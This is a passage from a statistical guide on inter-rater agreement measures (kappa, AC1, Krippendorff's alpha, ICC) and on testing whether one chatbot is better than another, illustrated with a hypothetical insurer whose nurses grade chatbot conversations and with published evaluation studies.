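Raw agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how common each answer was. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 chatbot responses about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair, but OpenAI doesn't report kappa. If half of the responses were undesirable, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If a fifth were, it would be between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI deliberately tested difficult cases, so bad responses were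 probably common and the higher range seems more likely. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), graders choosing between competing responses agreed 72.1% of the time, and a version of kappa was 0.42.

### When harm is rare

The two sets of 100 conversations show how kappa changes when one answer is rare. The table also gives Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently from kappa, and the probability that one nurse saw harm in a conversation if the other did.

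| Both saw harm | Neither did | Split | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | If one saw harm, the other did too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 8 | 92% | 0.29 | 0.91 | 33% |
| 46 | 46 | 8 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 92% |

The kappa in the first row is low because the nurses agreed that most conversations were harmless but mostly disagreed about which ones were harmful. Statisticians sometimes call a low kappa like this a paradox.

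However, kappa also falls when harm is rarer, even if the graders are just as skilled. Suppose each nurse catches 80% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. If half of the conversations are dangerous, two nurses will agree on 82% of them, with a kappa of 0.63. If 1% are dangerous, they will agree on 96%, but kappa will be only 0.22. Kappas from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless harm was about equally common in both.

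If one grader gives the same answer every time, kappa is exactly zero, no matter how often the graders agree. This happened in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about harm from AI, so the paper also reports raw agreement and AC1.

With two categories, AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of conversations that the graders flagged. When harm is rare, this estimate is close to 0, whereas kappa's is close to 1. The same grades can therefore look much more reliable under AC1 than under kappa. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, graders answered yes to one yes-or-no criterion only 11.8% of the time. Kappa for that criterion was 0.41, and AC1 was 0.85.

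An AC1 of 0.91 would make Nora and Omar look like reliable judges of harm, although they flagged mostly different conversations. The insurer should therefore also publish how many conversations both nurses flagged, how many neither flagged, how many only Nora flagged, and how many only Omar flagged. The last two counts show whether one nurse flags more readily than the other, which kappa can fail to reflect. If Omar had flagged all eight disputed conversations and Nora none, kappa would be slightly higher, at 0.31.

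If the random sample contains too few dangerous conversations to show whether the nurses can recognise them, the insurer can also have the nurses grade a second set that contains many, and report that result separately.

### Krippendorff's alpha and scores on a scale

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

*alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)*

Researchers choose how much each kind of disagreement counts. For a yes-or-no question, every mismatch counts the same. For marks from 1 to 5, they often square the difference, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. On Nora and Omar's first 100 conversations, alpha is 0.29, practically the same as kappa.

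Alpha also works with any number of graders and with missing scores, so the insurer can calculate it across all 48 conversations. Caban (2026) points out in *Measurement Without Validity* that Cohen's kappa assumes the same two graders throughout. The insurer's four nurses form six pairs, so it could calculate kappa for each pair, but each pair shares only eight conversations, which is too few for a useful result.

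The next table broadly follows the advice of Caban and of James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measures of agreement.

| Scores | Graders | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no or other categories | The same two for every conversation | Cohen's kappa |
| Yes/no or other categories | Three or more, or changing pairs, with equally many grades per conversation | Fleiss' kappa, an extension of the same idea |
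| Ordered scale, such as 1 to 5 | The same two for every conversation | Weighted kappa, which gives credit for near misses, or alpha |
| Any of these | Some scores missing, or more graders for some conversations than others | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Numerical scores, or averages of several graders | Two or more | Intraclass correlation |

Of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban examined, 26 gave no coefficient of agreement between graders and another five gave only raw agreement. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different failings, and some had no human graders to compare, so these counts can't be used as estimates for the whole field. Caban also classed 80% of the papers as using the wrong measure, reporting it incompletely or giving none. That figure is less certain, because when three language models repeated the classification, alpha between them and Caban was only 0.55 on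 whether a paper had used its measure properly.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between conversations. The formula that Müller and colleagues used for the reliability of one grader is one version, the absolute-agreement ICC, in which differences in severity count as error. The consistency ICC leaves severity out:

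*consistency ICC = variation between conversations ÷ (variation between conversations + leftover variation)*

Suppose Petra gives four conversations scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and Nora gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The variance between conversations is 1.67, and the variance in grader severity is 0.50. The residual variance is zero because Nora always scores exactly one point higher. The consistency ICC is 1.67 ÷ 1.67 = 1.0, and the absolute-agreement ICC is 1.67 ÷ (1.67 + 0.50) = 0.77.

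Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, report both versions because they answer different questions. Consistency shows whether graders agree on which responses are better, while absolute agreement also depends on whether they use the scale in the same way. Other measures give yet other results for Petra and Nora's eight scores:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
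| Raw agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa, treating the scores as unordered categories | −0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, with squared differences | 0.71 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.77 |
| Consistency ICC | 1.00 |

The arithmetic is right in every row, but unweighted kappa is a poor choice here because it ignores how close the scores are. A negative kappa means the graders gave the same score less often than chance would predict, yet these two nurses ranked the conversations in exactly the same order. Caban found five papers that used unweighted kappa on an ordered scale.

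The insurer should choose its ICC based on how it will use the scores. If each nurse reads both chatbots' conversations on a scenario, her severity cancels out when the chatbots are compared, and the consistency ICC is more relevant. If the insurer will buy only a chatbot that averages at least 3.5, the nurses' severity can determine whether a chatbot qualifies, so the insurer needs the absolute-agreement ICC. If a report gives "an ICC of 0.8" without naming the version, readers can't tell whether the graders used the same standard.

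### Near-zero agreement on good answers

Like kappa, the ICC depends on the material being graded as well as the graders. Okenla, John and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-First Quantized AI*, tested a maternal-health assistant that runs on a phone without an internet connection. Three clinicians scored 150 of its answers from 0 to 4 on five criteria. These were single answers to separate questions, not whole conversations. The average score was 3.80, and 147 of the 150 answers passed. The table covers the 147 answers that all three clinicians fully scored.

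| Criterion | Each clinician's average | Absolute-agreement ICC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 3.98, 3.93, 3.98 | 0.31 | 0.00 to 0.43 |
| Correctness | 3.98, 3.65, 3.97 | 0.25 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Relevance | 3.98, 3.67, 3.97 | 0.22 | 0.00 to 0.51 |
| Completeness | 3.97, 2.63, 3.97 | 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.18 |
| Safety | 4.00, 3.50, 3.97 | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.10 |

The second clinician was stricter than the others, especially about completeness, but this explains only part of the low agreement. A consistency ICC ignores differences in strictness, and the variances that Okenla and colleagues published imply values of about 0.17 for completeness and 0.06 for safety. The clinicians therefore barely agreed on which answers were safer.

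The other two clinicians gave nearly every answer full marks for safety, so their scores varied little. The low ICC shows that these safety scores can't reliably rank the answers. It doesn't show that the clinicians would disagree about a plainly dangerous answer, because the study had hardly any. The average score also depended on who did the grading, with safety averages of 4.00 and 3.50.

The clinicians also noted whether each answer contained a critical error. One clinician flagged one answer, and the other two flagged none. That clinician agreed with each colleague on 149 of 150 answers, or 99.3%, but kappa for both pairs is zero. Okenla and colleagues failed any answer with at least one flag, so they failed this one.

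### How reliable an average is

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of several graders' average from *r*, the ICC for a single grader, and *k*, the number of graders:

*reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

In the maternal-health study, the ICC for one grader was 0.31 for clarity. At that ICC, the average of three graders has a reliability of (3 × 0.31) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.31) = 0.57, and reaching 0.75 would take seven graders. *PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) reports that reaching 0.75 would take 57 graders at an ICC of 0.05.

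Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender's own study, in which crowd workers rated the creativity of drawings by AI models, shows how to plan the number of graders. A pilot with 30 drawings gave a single-grader ICC of 0.33, which would require seven graders. Because a pilot that small is imprecise, they planned for the lower end of the ICC's confidence interval, 0.21, and used 12. In the main study, the single-grader ICC was only 0.25, and the ICC for the average of 12 graders was 0.80. With seven graders, the formula predicts about 0.70, assuming that additional graders are as good as the first ones and make independent mistakes.

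The same scores can seem more or less reliable depending on whether a report gives the reliability of a single grader or of the panel's average. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for a single grader was 0.57, while the ICC for the average of the whole panel was 0.80. The higher figure was appropriate because the researchers analyzed the panel's averages and majority verdicts. In the insurer's report, a figure for the average would mislead readers because only one nurse grades most of the conversations.

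### Why cut-offs are conventions

Researchers often call agreement acceptable once it passes about 0.7. Such cutoffs are conventions, and the common scales differ. A coefficient of 0.65 counts as "substantial" on the scale Landis and Koch proposed for kappa in 1977. For an ICC, it is "good" by Cicchetti's guidelines but "moderate" by Koo and Li's. For alpha, Krippendorff sets a minimum of 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones, so 0.65 is too low for either.

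Caban objects that Landis and Koch designed their scale for behavioural science and that it has no special authority in AI evaluation, and proposes an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 when the scores decide whether a company may release a system. Requiring higher agreement when more is at stake makes sense, but these minimums are also a matter of judgement.

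A fixed minimum for kappa can also penalise researchers for studying rare harms. The two nurses who catch 80% of dangers would meet a minimum of 0.6 if half of the conversations were dangerous but miss it if only 1% were, even though they made each kind of mistake at the same rate.

How much agreement the insurer needs depends on the decision it is making. Judging one conversation requires more reliable scores than ranking two chatbots. The insurer should set a minimum level of agreement before grading starts and explain why it is high enough for the decision.

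### One coefficient per criterion, with an interval

A single agreement figure for the whole rubric can hide a criterion that graders apply inconsistently, as VERA-MH's pooled alpha of 0.77 did. Measuring agreement on each criterion separately lets researchers keep the reliable criteria and drop or rewrite the others.

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) measured agreement between graders in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, a study of 15 chatbots. Each chatbot received the same 30 messages, one a day, from an invented user who was gradually becoming psychotic. Four trained psychology students independently graded all 449 replies. Alpha was 0.76 for how far the chatbot had recognised the user's condition. The ICC for this criterion was 0.82 for a single student's grades and 0.95 for the average of all four students' grades, so the researchers built their main analysis on it. Alpha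 was only 0.35 for emotional support, and they treated those results as a rough indication.

Each coefficient also needs a confidence interval, because it comes from a limited number of conversations. Okenla and colleagues used bootstrapping, in which they drew 147 questions at random from their 147, allowing repeats, and recalculated the ICC. They did this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For correctness, it ran from 0.00 to 0.56, so agreement could have been anything from none to moderate. If the insurer's 48 conversations give an ICC of 0.50, the interval will run from roughly 0.25 to 0.70.

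This method resamples the questions but keeps the same three clinicians, so it shows how much the ICC might change with other questions but not with other clinicians. Because one clinician was so much stricter than the other two, a different panel could easily have produced a different ICC.

A low coefficient before adjudication can also be a sign of a badly worded question. In Sterna and colleagues' study, the students also marked the first reply in which a chatbot told the user to stop talking to it and see a professional. Alpha was 0.17 because the students interpreted the grading instruction inconsistently, and it was unclear whether simply recommending treatment counted. The researchers then wrote separate definitions for recommending professional help and for telling the user to step away from the chatbot, and an adjudicator recoded the flagged replies.

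Two people independently coded a random fifth of the replies under the new definitions, reaching a kappa of 0.90 on stepping away from the chatbot and 0.68 on professional help. Because Sterna and colleagues reported agreement as well as the adjudicator's answers, readers can see that the original question was unclear and how much better the new ones worked.

### When disagreement is information

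Graders sometimes disagree because of error, but on some criteria they may disagree because they have different ideas of a good reply. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that averaging their scores can then hide important differences between them.

Three psychiatrists scored 360 single replies from four chatbots to invented messages about mental health. They didn't know which chatbot had written each reply, and they had practised together for 90 minutes. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.30 for active listening down to 0.09 for boundaries, which covered how clearly the chatbot explained its limitations. On boundaries, psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5, including 163 of the 170 replies that psychiatrist A gave a 4.

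In later interviews, C explained that a reply deserved a high score only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy. Their scores would average about 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's standard. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging is a policy choice, because it creates a compromise that nobody has defended. They also doubt that more discussion would help, since it might only push one psychiatrist to give up a reasonable professional view.

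The interviews make this explanation convincing for the boundaries scores, but it is less clear that it holds for the whole study. Jafari and colleagues read the alpha of −0.20 for boundaries as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low, but alpha can also be negative when one grader is consistently harsher than another. If one grader always gave 4 and another always gave 2, alpha would be about −1, although neither distinguished one reply from another. The ICC for boundaries was slightly positive, which suggests that the psychiatrists agreed weakly about which replies were better.

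The paper also describes its two harm scales inconsistently, once with 5 as the best score and once with higher scores meaning more harm. Psychiatrist C averaged more than 4.7 on both scales. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as C seeing more danger than the others, which would fit C's strictness elsewhere. But if 5 was the best score, C thought nearly all the replies were harmless and was not consistently strict.

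A better rubric could also remove part of the disagreement about boundaries. Graders could record separately whether the chatbot said it was an AI and whether it suggested professional help. A and C would probably agree on both. They would still disagree about whether a reply without a reminder is acceptable, but the organisation running the study could decide that openly instead of letting it depend on which psychiatrists it hired.

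Hidden repeats can show whether a grader's unusual scores reflect a settled view. If Omar gives a conversation a 2 for support both times and Nora gives it a 4 both times, they probably have different standards. Jafari and colleagues couldn't check this because each psychiatrist scored each reply only once. But a settled view can still be wrong. If Omar consistently passes replies that approve too much paracetamol, the insurer should correct him, because there is a right answer about the dose.

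Even where no grader is wrong, anyone who publishes an average has to say whose opinions it represents. Suppose the insurer asks its members which chatbot is clearer. Members under 65 give A an average of 4.0 and B 3.5, while older members give A 3.0 and B 4.0. The result depends on how many of each the insurer recruits:

| Share of graders under 65 | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in an online panel | 3.8 | 3.6 |
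| 40%, as among the insurer's members | 3.4 | 3.8 |

Both sets of averages are correct for the people who took part, but only the second describes the insurer's members. Recruiting a thousand more people from the online panel would not change the winner. The insurer can weight the panel's scores to match its membership. It should also publish the averages for each age group, because a chatbot that suits younger members may confuse older ones.

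The same applies to experts. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had all trained in the United States, and three people are too few to represent American psychiatry, let alone the profession worldwide. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to describe their approach before they start and keeping scores from different approaches separate. They also suggest extra human review for the replies on which experts disagree most. Researchers could follow both recommendations and still report an average, provided they describe the graders, explain how they chose them and show how far apart the scores were.

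## From grades to a claim that one chatbot is better

Suppose the insurer repeats its study with a better plan, testing both chatbots on the same 100 scenarios. Each nurse grades both conversations for 25 of them. A second nurse regrades 48 conversations, and the two sets of scores agree well. Chatbot A scores 0.25 points higher. The nurses could agree just as well if the chatbots were equally good, so their agreement doesn't prove that A's lead is real.

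### Agreement and differences between chatbots

Whether A is better depends on how the chatbots would do on other scenarios, graded by other nurses. Even if the nurses agreed perfectly about ten scenarios, six wins for A and four for B would be almost no evidence that A is better, because two equally good chatbots would produce a split at least that uneven about 75% of the time.

Poor agreement between graders makes a difference between chatbots harder to detect, but a large enough study can still detect it. Suppose the reliability of one nurse's score is only 0.30, and scores for each chatbot have a standard deviation of 1. With 400 conversations per chatbot, divided among many nurses, the standard error of the gap between the average scores would be about 0.07, so a true gap of 0.3 would be easy to detect.

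Two datasets in *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) illustrate both points. *STABLEVAL* proposes combining graders' labels by giving more weight to graders who seem accurate. In one dataset, two experts graded 39 medical summaries from six systems and agreed on 69% of them. Five of the six systems changed rank when the researchers replaced majority voting with their weighted method. Each system had only four to eight summaries, so its rank depended on a few grades.

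The other dataset, MT-Bench, contains experts' choices between answers from six older language models. Agreement was only 53%, but both methods ranked the models in the same order. Each model had 160 answers, and most gaps between models were large. The 53% probably understates how well the experts agreed, because experts can prefer an answer to a weaker one and reject it for a stronger one without disagreeing about its quality.

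In *ReproHum*, Arvan and Parde repeated a study of four systems that paraphrase sentences. Their graders agreed only moderately with one another, but the four systems still ranked in the same order as in the original study.

### Treating every grade as independent

A's lead in the new study varies a great deal between nurses:

| Nurse | Scenarios | A's average lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| Nora | 25 | 0.65 |
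| Omar | 25 | 0.45 |
| Petra | 25 | 0.05 |
| Sam | 25 | −0.15 |
| All | 100 | 0.25 |

A common mistake is to treat the 100 differences between A and B as independent. If their standard deviation is 1.0, the standard error is 1.0 ÷ √100 = 0.10. The lead is then 2.5 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.014. This would mean that two equally good chatbots would produce a gap this large in about one study in 70.

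But 25 of those differences come from Nora, and whatever makes her like A affects all of them. For estimating what nurses in general would think, the insurer has a sample of only four people. Their averages have a standard deviation of 0.37, so the standard error is 0.37 ÷ √4 = 0.18. The lead is now 1.4 standard errors, and the p-value is 0.26. The 95% interval runs from −0.33 to 0.83, so nurses in general might well prefer B.

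Even if the nurses all had the same tastes, their averages would vary somewhat because each nurse read different scenarios. But chance alone would give a standard deviation of only about 0.20, so their tastes probably do differ.

In their multi-level study, Pandita and colleagues used real ratings from DICES to measure how much this mistake matters. DICES is a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations in which each of 123 people labelled every conversation for safety. The researchers repeatedly drew ratings from it to simulate smaller studies, each comparing two artificial models that predicted the human labels. Both models' answers came from the same pool of ratings, but the researchers changed 30% of one model's answers at random, so a good test should show that this model is worse.

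With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.019 when the simulation drew raters separately for each conversation, which ignores who gave which ratings. It rose to 0.045 when the simulation kept the same raters throughout. Both values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the second is only slightly below it.

Accounting for who gave each rating mattered more when the models were closer. With 20% of the answers changed, 25,000 ratings were enough to find a significant difference in accuracy if the analysis ignored who gave them. When the analysis accounted for the graders, the difference was not significant even with 50,000 ratings. Similarly, accounting for graders increased the number of ratings needed for the batched toxicity comments by up to fivefold.

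The people in DICES judged conversations with a chatbot, and the two models being compared predicted those judgements rather than being judged themselves. The figures therefore apply to the insurer's study only by analogy. The correction there could be larger or smaller, depending on how much the nurses' tastes differ.

### Keeping track of who gave each grade

One solution is a two-way bootstrap, which Pandita and colleagues used on DICES. If all four nurses had graded all 100 scenarios, the insurer could run it like this:

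1. For each nurse and scenario, subtract B's score from A's.
2. Draw 100 scenarios at random from the 100, allowing repeats.
3. Draw four nurses at random from the four, also allowing repeats.
4. Average the differences for those nurses on those scenarios.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

An ordinary bootstrap leaves out step 3. With step 3, Nora might count twice in one round and Sam not at all, so the interval reflects how much the result depends on who graded. In the insurer's actual study, each nurse has her own 25 scenarios, so the insurer should draw nurses first and then scenarios from each chosen nurse's 25.

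Four nurses are too few for either version to work well. There are only 35 different combinations to draw, and the interval usually comes out too narrow.

The other solution is a mixed model, a regression that estimates several parts of a score at once:

1. Put each grade on its own row, beside the names of the chatbot, the scenario and the nurse.
2. Enter the chatbot as a fixed effect, meaning the difference the insurer wants to estimate.
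3. Enter scenarios and nurses as random effects, which treats them as samples from larger groups.
4. Let the gap between the chatbots vary from nurse to nurse.
5. Read off the estimated gap and its interval, with a correction for the small number of nurses.

Step 4 is easy to forget. Without it, the model corrects for Nora's generosity but still counts her liking for A as 25 separate pieces of evidence, so the p-value would return to roughly 0.014. If several nurses grade each scenario, the model should also let the gap vary between scenarios.

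A mixed model handles missing grades and unequal workloads better than a bootstrap does. But it still has only four nurses from which to estimate how much nurses' tastes vary, so the insurer would gain more from hiring extra nurses than from a more sophisticated analysis.

### How small a difference a study can detect

Before grading starts, the insurer should work out whether its study is big enough to find the difference it cares about. For pairwise choices, Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple rule:

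*choices needed ≈ 2.63 ÷ (win rate − 0.5)²*

With that many choices, a study has a 90% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level. The number rises quickly as the chatbots get closer:

| Better chatbot's true win rate | Choices needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 66 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 56% | 731 |
| 55% | 1,052 |
| 53% | 2,922 |

Lee applied the standard version of this calculation to Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 choices each, the typical pair was so unequal that 26 choices would have been enough. But in six pairs the better model won no more than 60% of the time, and the typical one of these would need 506 choices. On MT-Bench, three of 15 pairs were that close, and the typical one would need 1,878.

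The rule leaves out ties and assumes that every choice is independent. Lee also gives a formula for choices that are all slightly correlated, where *n* is the number needed if they were independent and *r* is the correlation between any two of them:

*choices needed = n × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − n × r)*

For a win rate of 55%, a correlation of 0.0001 raises the number of choices needed from 1,051 to 1,174. At 0.001, *n* × *r* exceeds 1, and no number of choices is enough. These figures assume the worst case, as if one nurse had made every choice. Spreading the choices across many nurses makes the problem much smaller.

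Lee reports that correlation made practically no difference in the Arena data. However, that check allowed only for correlation between choices about the same prompt, and visitors to the site rarely repeat a prompt. The check could not have detected correlation between choices by the same person.

Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 choices to estimate the win rate, and gives the example of a chatbot that wins 56% of 50 choices. With so few choices, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 70%, so the full study might need 66 choices, or the other chatbot might be better. The insurer would do better to choose the smallest difference that would change its decision and plan the study around it.

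For scores, the corresponding rule is:

*scenarios needed ≈ 10.5 × (standard deviation of the differences ÷ smallest gap that matters)²*

With a standard deviation of 1.0, finding a gap of 0.25 would take 168 scenarios. With only 100, the insurer could reliably detect a gap of about 0.32 or more. This rule also doesn't account for differences in the nurses' tastes, which adding scenarios won't average out.

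Lee stresses that finding no significant difference does not show that the chatbots are equal. The insurer's interval of −0.33 to 0.83 includes zero, but it also includes a large lead for A. To claim that the chatbots are about equally good, the insurer should decide in advance how small a gap would be unimportant, perhaps 0.2, and then show that the whole interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

### Leaving out graders and swapping their labels

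Bonagiri and colleagues suggest testing how much a ranking depends on its graders by comparing the ranking from all of them with rankings from random subsets. They measure agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The ranking's stability is the average tau over many subsets.

When comparing two chatbots, the insurer can check whether the result depends on one nurse by leaving out each nurse in turn. A's lead falls to 0.12 without Nora and rises to 0.38 without Sam. A stays ahead whichever nurse is left out, but the p-value that accounts for differences between nurses is still 0.26, and leaving out both Nora and Omar would put B ahead by 0.05, so this check can't replace the interval.

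Weighting graders by their apparent accuracy doesn't always make a ranking more stable. On MT-Bench, which had 65 graders, the models' positions varied less under Bonagiri and colleagues' method than under majority voting. On the medical summaries, which two experts graded, the models' positions varied more. Two graders provide too little information to tell which is more accurate.

When two people have graded the same material, researchers can also recalculate every conclusion with the second person's labels. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, a study of safety checks for mental-health chatbots. Two trainee clinical psychologists labelled 94 user messages, for example on whether a reply would have to include a crisis line. They agreed on 41 messages, settled 52 by a rule they had chosen in advance, and kept both labels for the last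 one.

The researchers then repeated their analysis using the second clinician's labels instead of the final ones. No conclusion changed direction. The largest shift was 9.8 percentage points, in how often an automated grader missed the need for a crisis line, so the direction of that result is more reliable than its exact size.

The insurer could do the same if two nurses graded all 200 conversations. Suppose the first finds dangerous advice in four of A's conversations and nine of B's, while the second finds it in eight of A's and seven of B's. The insurer then has no basis for calling A safer, even if an adjudicator's final answers favour A. The check takes a few minutes once the grading is done, and more studies should use it.

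### Testing several criteria

The more criteria a study tests, the more likely it is to find a difference by chance. If two chatbots are equally good and the insurer tests four independent criteria at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false finding is 19%. With 32 criteria, it is 81%. Nurses' marks on different criteria tend to be correlated, so the true figures would be lower, but still too high.

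There are two common corrections. Bonferroni's divides the 5% limit by the number of criteria, which keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict, and aims to keep the expected share of false findings among the reported ones below 5%. The researchers rank the p-values from smallest to largest and give each its own limit:

*limit = rank ÷ number of criteria × 0.05*

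They then find the largest p-value that is within its limit, and report that criterion and every one ranked above it. Suppose the insurer gets these results:

| Criterion | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | No correction | Benjamini-Hochberg | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.004 | 0.0125 | Significant | Significant | Significant |
| Attention | 0.022 | 0.0250 | Significant | Significant | No |
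| Safety | 0.045 | 0.0375 | Significant | No | No |
| Clarity | 0.300 | 0.0500 | No | No | No |

A safety difference that is no longer statistically significant after the correction doesn't mean that the two chatbots are equally safe. If safety matters most, the insurer should name it as the main criterion before grading starts and test it first, without a correction. The correction can then apply only to the other criteria.

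Nagda and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction in their video study, which compared physicians with two versions of AMIE. For each measure, they tested for any difference among the three, then compared them in pairs. In both steps, they matched consultations on the same scenario. On checklists written for each case, AMIE's video version scored 83% and the physicians 68%, with a corrected p-value of about one in a billion.

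That p-value assumes the 100 scenarios are independent, although only ten physicians held the consultations and 20 people graded them. A 15-point gap would probably still be statistically significant in an analysis that accounted for which physician and graders were involved, but the p-value would be much larger. Correcting for the number of criteria tested doesn't account for repeated grades from the same people.

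Researchers should also limit their claims about criteria on which graders disagree. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested what happens when a user asks a chatbot to act as an expert. A language model did most of the scoring. To check its scores, three people independently graded 100 pairs of responses without knowing which response in each pair came from the chatbot asked to act as an expert.

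Ji and colleagues treated the size of the effect as reliable for only two criteria, expert depth and how completely the chatbot followed a procedure. For unsupported claims and consistency across turns, they drew conclusions only about its direction. They only described the results for tone and consistency of style, because agreement on those was low. They didn't generalise from the result for factual correctness, despite high agreement, because the effect changed direction when a model from another company did the scoring.

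The insurer could copy this approach, but it has to set the required levels of agreement before it knows which chatbot won. Otherwise it could dismiss any criterion on which its favourite lost. It also can't drop safety just because the nurses disagree about it. It would need to define safety more clearly or assign more nurses to each conversation.

### What happened when other laboratories repeated the grading

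The best test of a claim is to repeat the study with new graders. ReproHum, a project involving many universities, did this for published studies in which people judged computer-written text. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) summarises eight repeats of six experiments. The texts were short, such as summaries and paraphrases, and long conversations might be harder to grade consistently.

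| What graders judged | Graders in the original study | Pairs of systems in the same order when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Whether paraphrases kept the meaning | Unknown (120 in each repeat) | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| Readability of questions and answers | 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 4 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
| Whether restyled sentences kept the meaning | 6 | 6 of 15 |
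| Factual errors in definitions | 2 | 1 of 3 |

The study of factual errors had the fewest graders. In the original, two people agreed that 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions contained an error. In the repeat, two other people put the figures at 57%, 51% and 54%, and nearly all of the difference between the systems disappeared. In the study of restyled sentences, the system that had originally scored highest came last in the repeat.

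When the readability study was repeated with new graders, the three systems ranked in the same order but all scored lower. One fell from 4.71 to 3.85 on a five-point scale, and the other two also fell by more than half a point. The new graders were apparently stricter, which matters if a buyer has set a minimum score.

The insurer has the same problem with its four nurses. Even if each nurse grades an equal share of both chatbots' conversations, an average of 3.6 has a 95% interval of about 2.8 to 4.4 from their differences in severity alone. The insurer therefore can't tell whether nurses in general would give a chatbot an average of at least 3.5.

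Belz and colleagues also compared results from 2023 to 2025. For each of 26 experiments, they calculated how far the scores varied between the original and its repeats, as a percentage of the average score. Variation was below 10% in eight experiments, which they consider good, and above about 30% in five, which they consider poor. It tended to be smaller with more graders and with fewer possible answers. It averaged 16% when graders compared systems with one another and 23% when they scored each system separately. The largest variation, 150%, came from a study in which two people counted repetitions.

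These patterns are consistent with the argument for using many graders and letting them compare chatbots directly. But they come from a few experiments on different tasks, and some of the studies that used comparisons also had far more graders, so the separate effects of comparison and grader numbers are uncertain.

A failed repeat doesn't show which of the two studies was wrong. In *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser could not reproduce an earlier result about the fluency of a model's writing. Their participants were more inclined to prefer one of the two texts. The difference was hard to explain because the researchers had limited information about the original study and could not see its participants' individual answers.

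### What a report should include

Many published studies leave out information that readers need to check them. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long pieces of computer-written text, including 40 papers on dialogue. Only 9% reported any statistical measure of confidence, and 46% reported agreement between graders. None had calculated in advance how many grades they needed. Among papers that gave the numbers of graders and graded items, the typical paper had three graders and 170 items.

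Mei and colleagues checked papers for 20 details, such as the instructions to graders, their pay and how the researchers settled disagreements. The typical paper included seven. Even a partial mention counted, so reporting is probably worse than this count suggests. The reviewers agreed only moderately about what a paper had reported, with a kappa of 0.51 on yes-or-no questions, so the percentages are approximate.

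They suggest that every study include at least a short paragraph on what the graders judged, who they were, how they trained and how well they agreed, and on how the researchers developed the criteria and analysed the grades. Their model paragraph describes their own review, but its agreement figures don't match those in their methods section. A paragraph like this is easy to get wrong and can't replace the data.

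The insurer should also publish every grade, with a code in place of each nurse's name. Other researchers could then leave out one nurse's grades or rerun the bootstrap. If the insurer publishes only averages, they can't find out that A's lead came mostly from two nurses, Nora and Omar.

### Matching the checks to the claim

A ranking, an average score and a rate of dangerous advice need different evidence. The rate is the hardest to establish because a study usually contains so few cases of dangerous advice. If the nurses correctly find none in 100 of A's conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If they find none from A and three from B, the difference could easily be luck, because even if the two chatbots were equally safe, all three cases would come from the same one a quarter of the time.

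The choice of scenarios also matters more for a rate. If the insurer deliberately wrote many dangerous ones, the rate applies to that test and not to its members' ordinary questions.

| Claim | Checks on the grading | Checks on the analysis | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking: "A is better than B" | The same nurses read both chatbots' conversations on each scenario, in shuffled order and without knowing which chatbot wrote them | The interval for the gap tracks nurses and scenarios and excludes zero; A stays ahead without any one nurse; the p-values allow for the number of criteria | High agreement between nurses |
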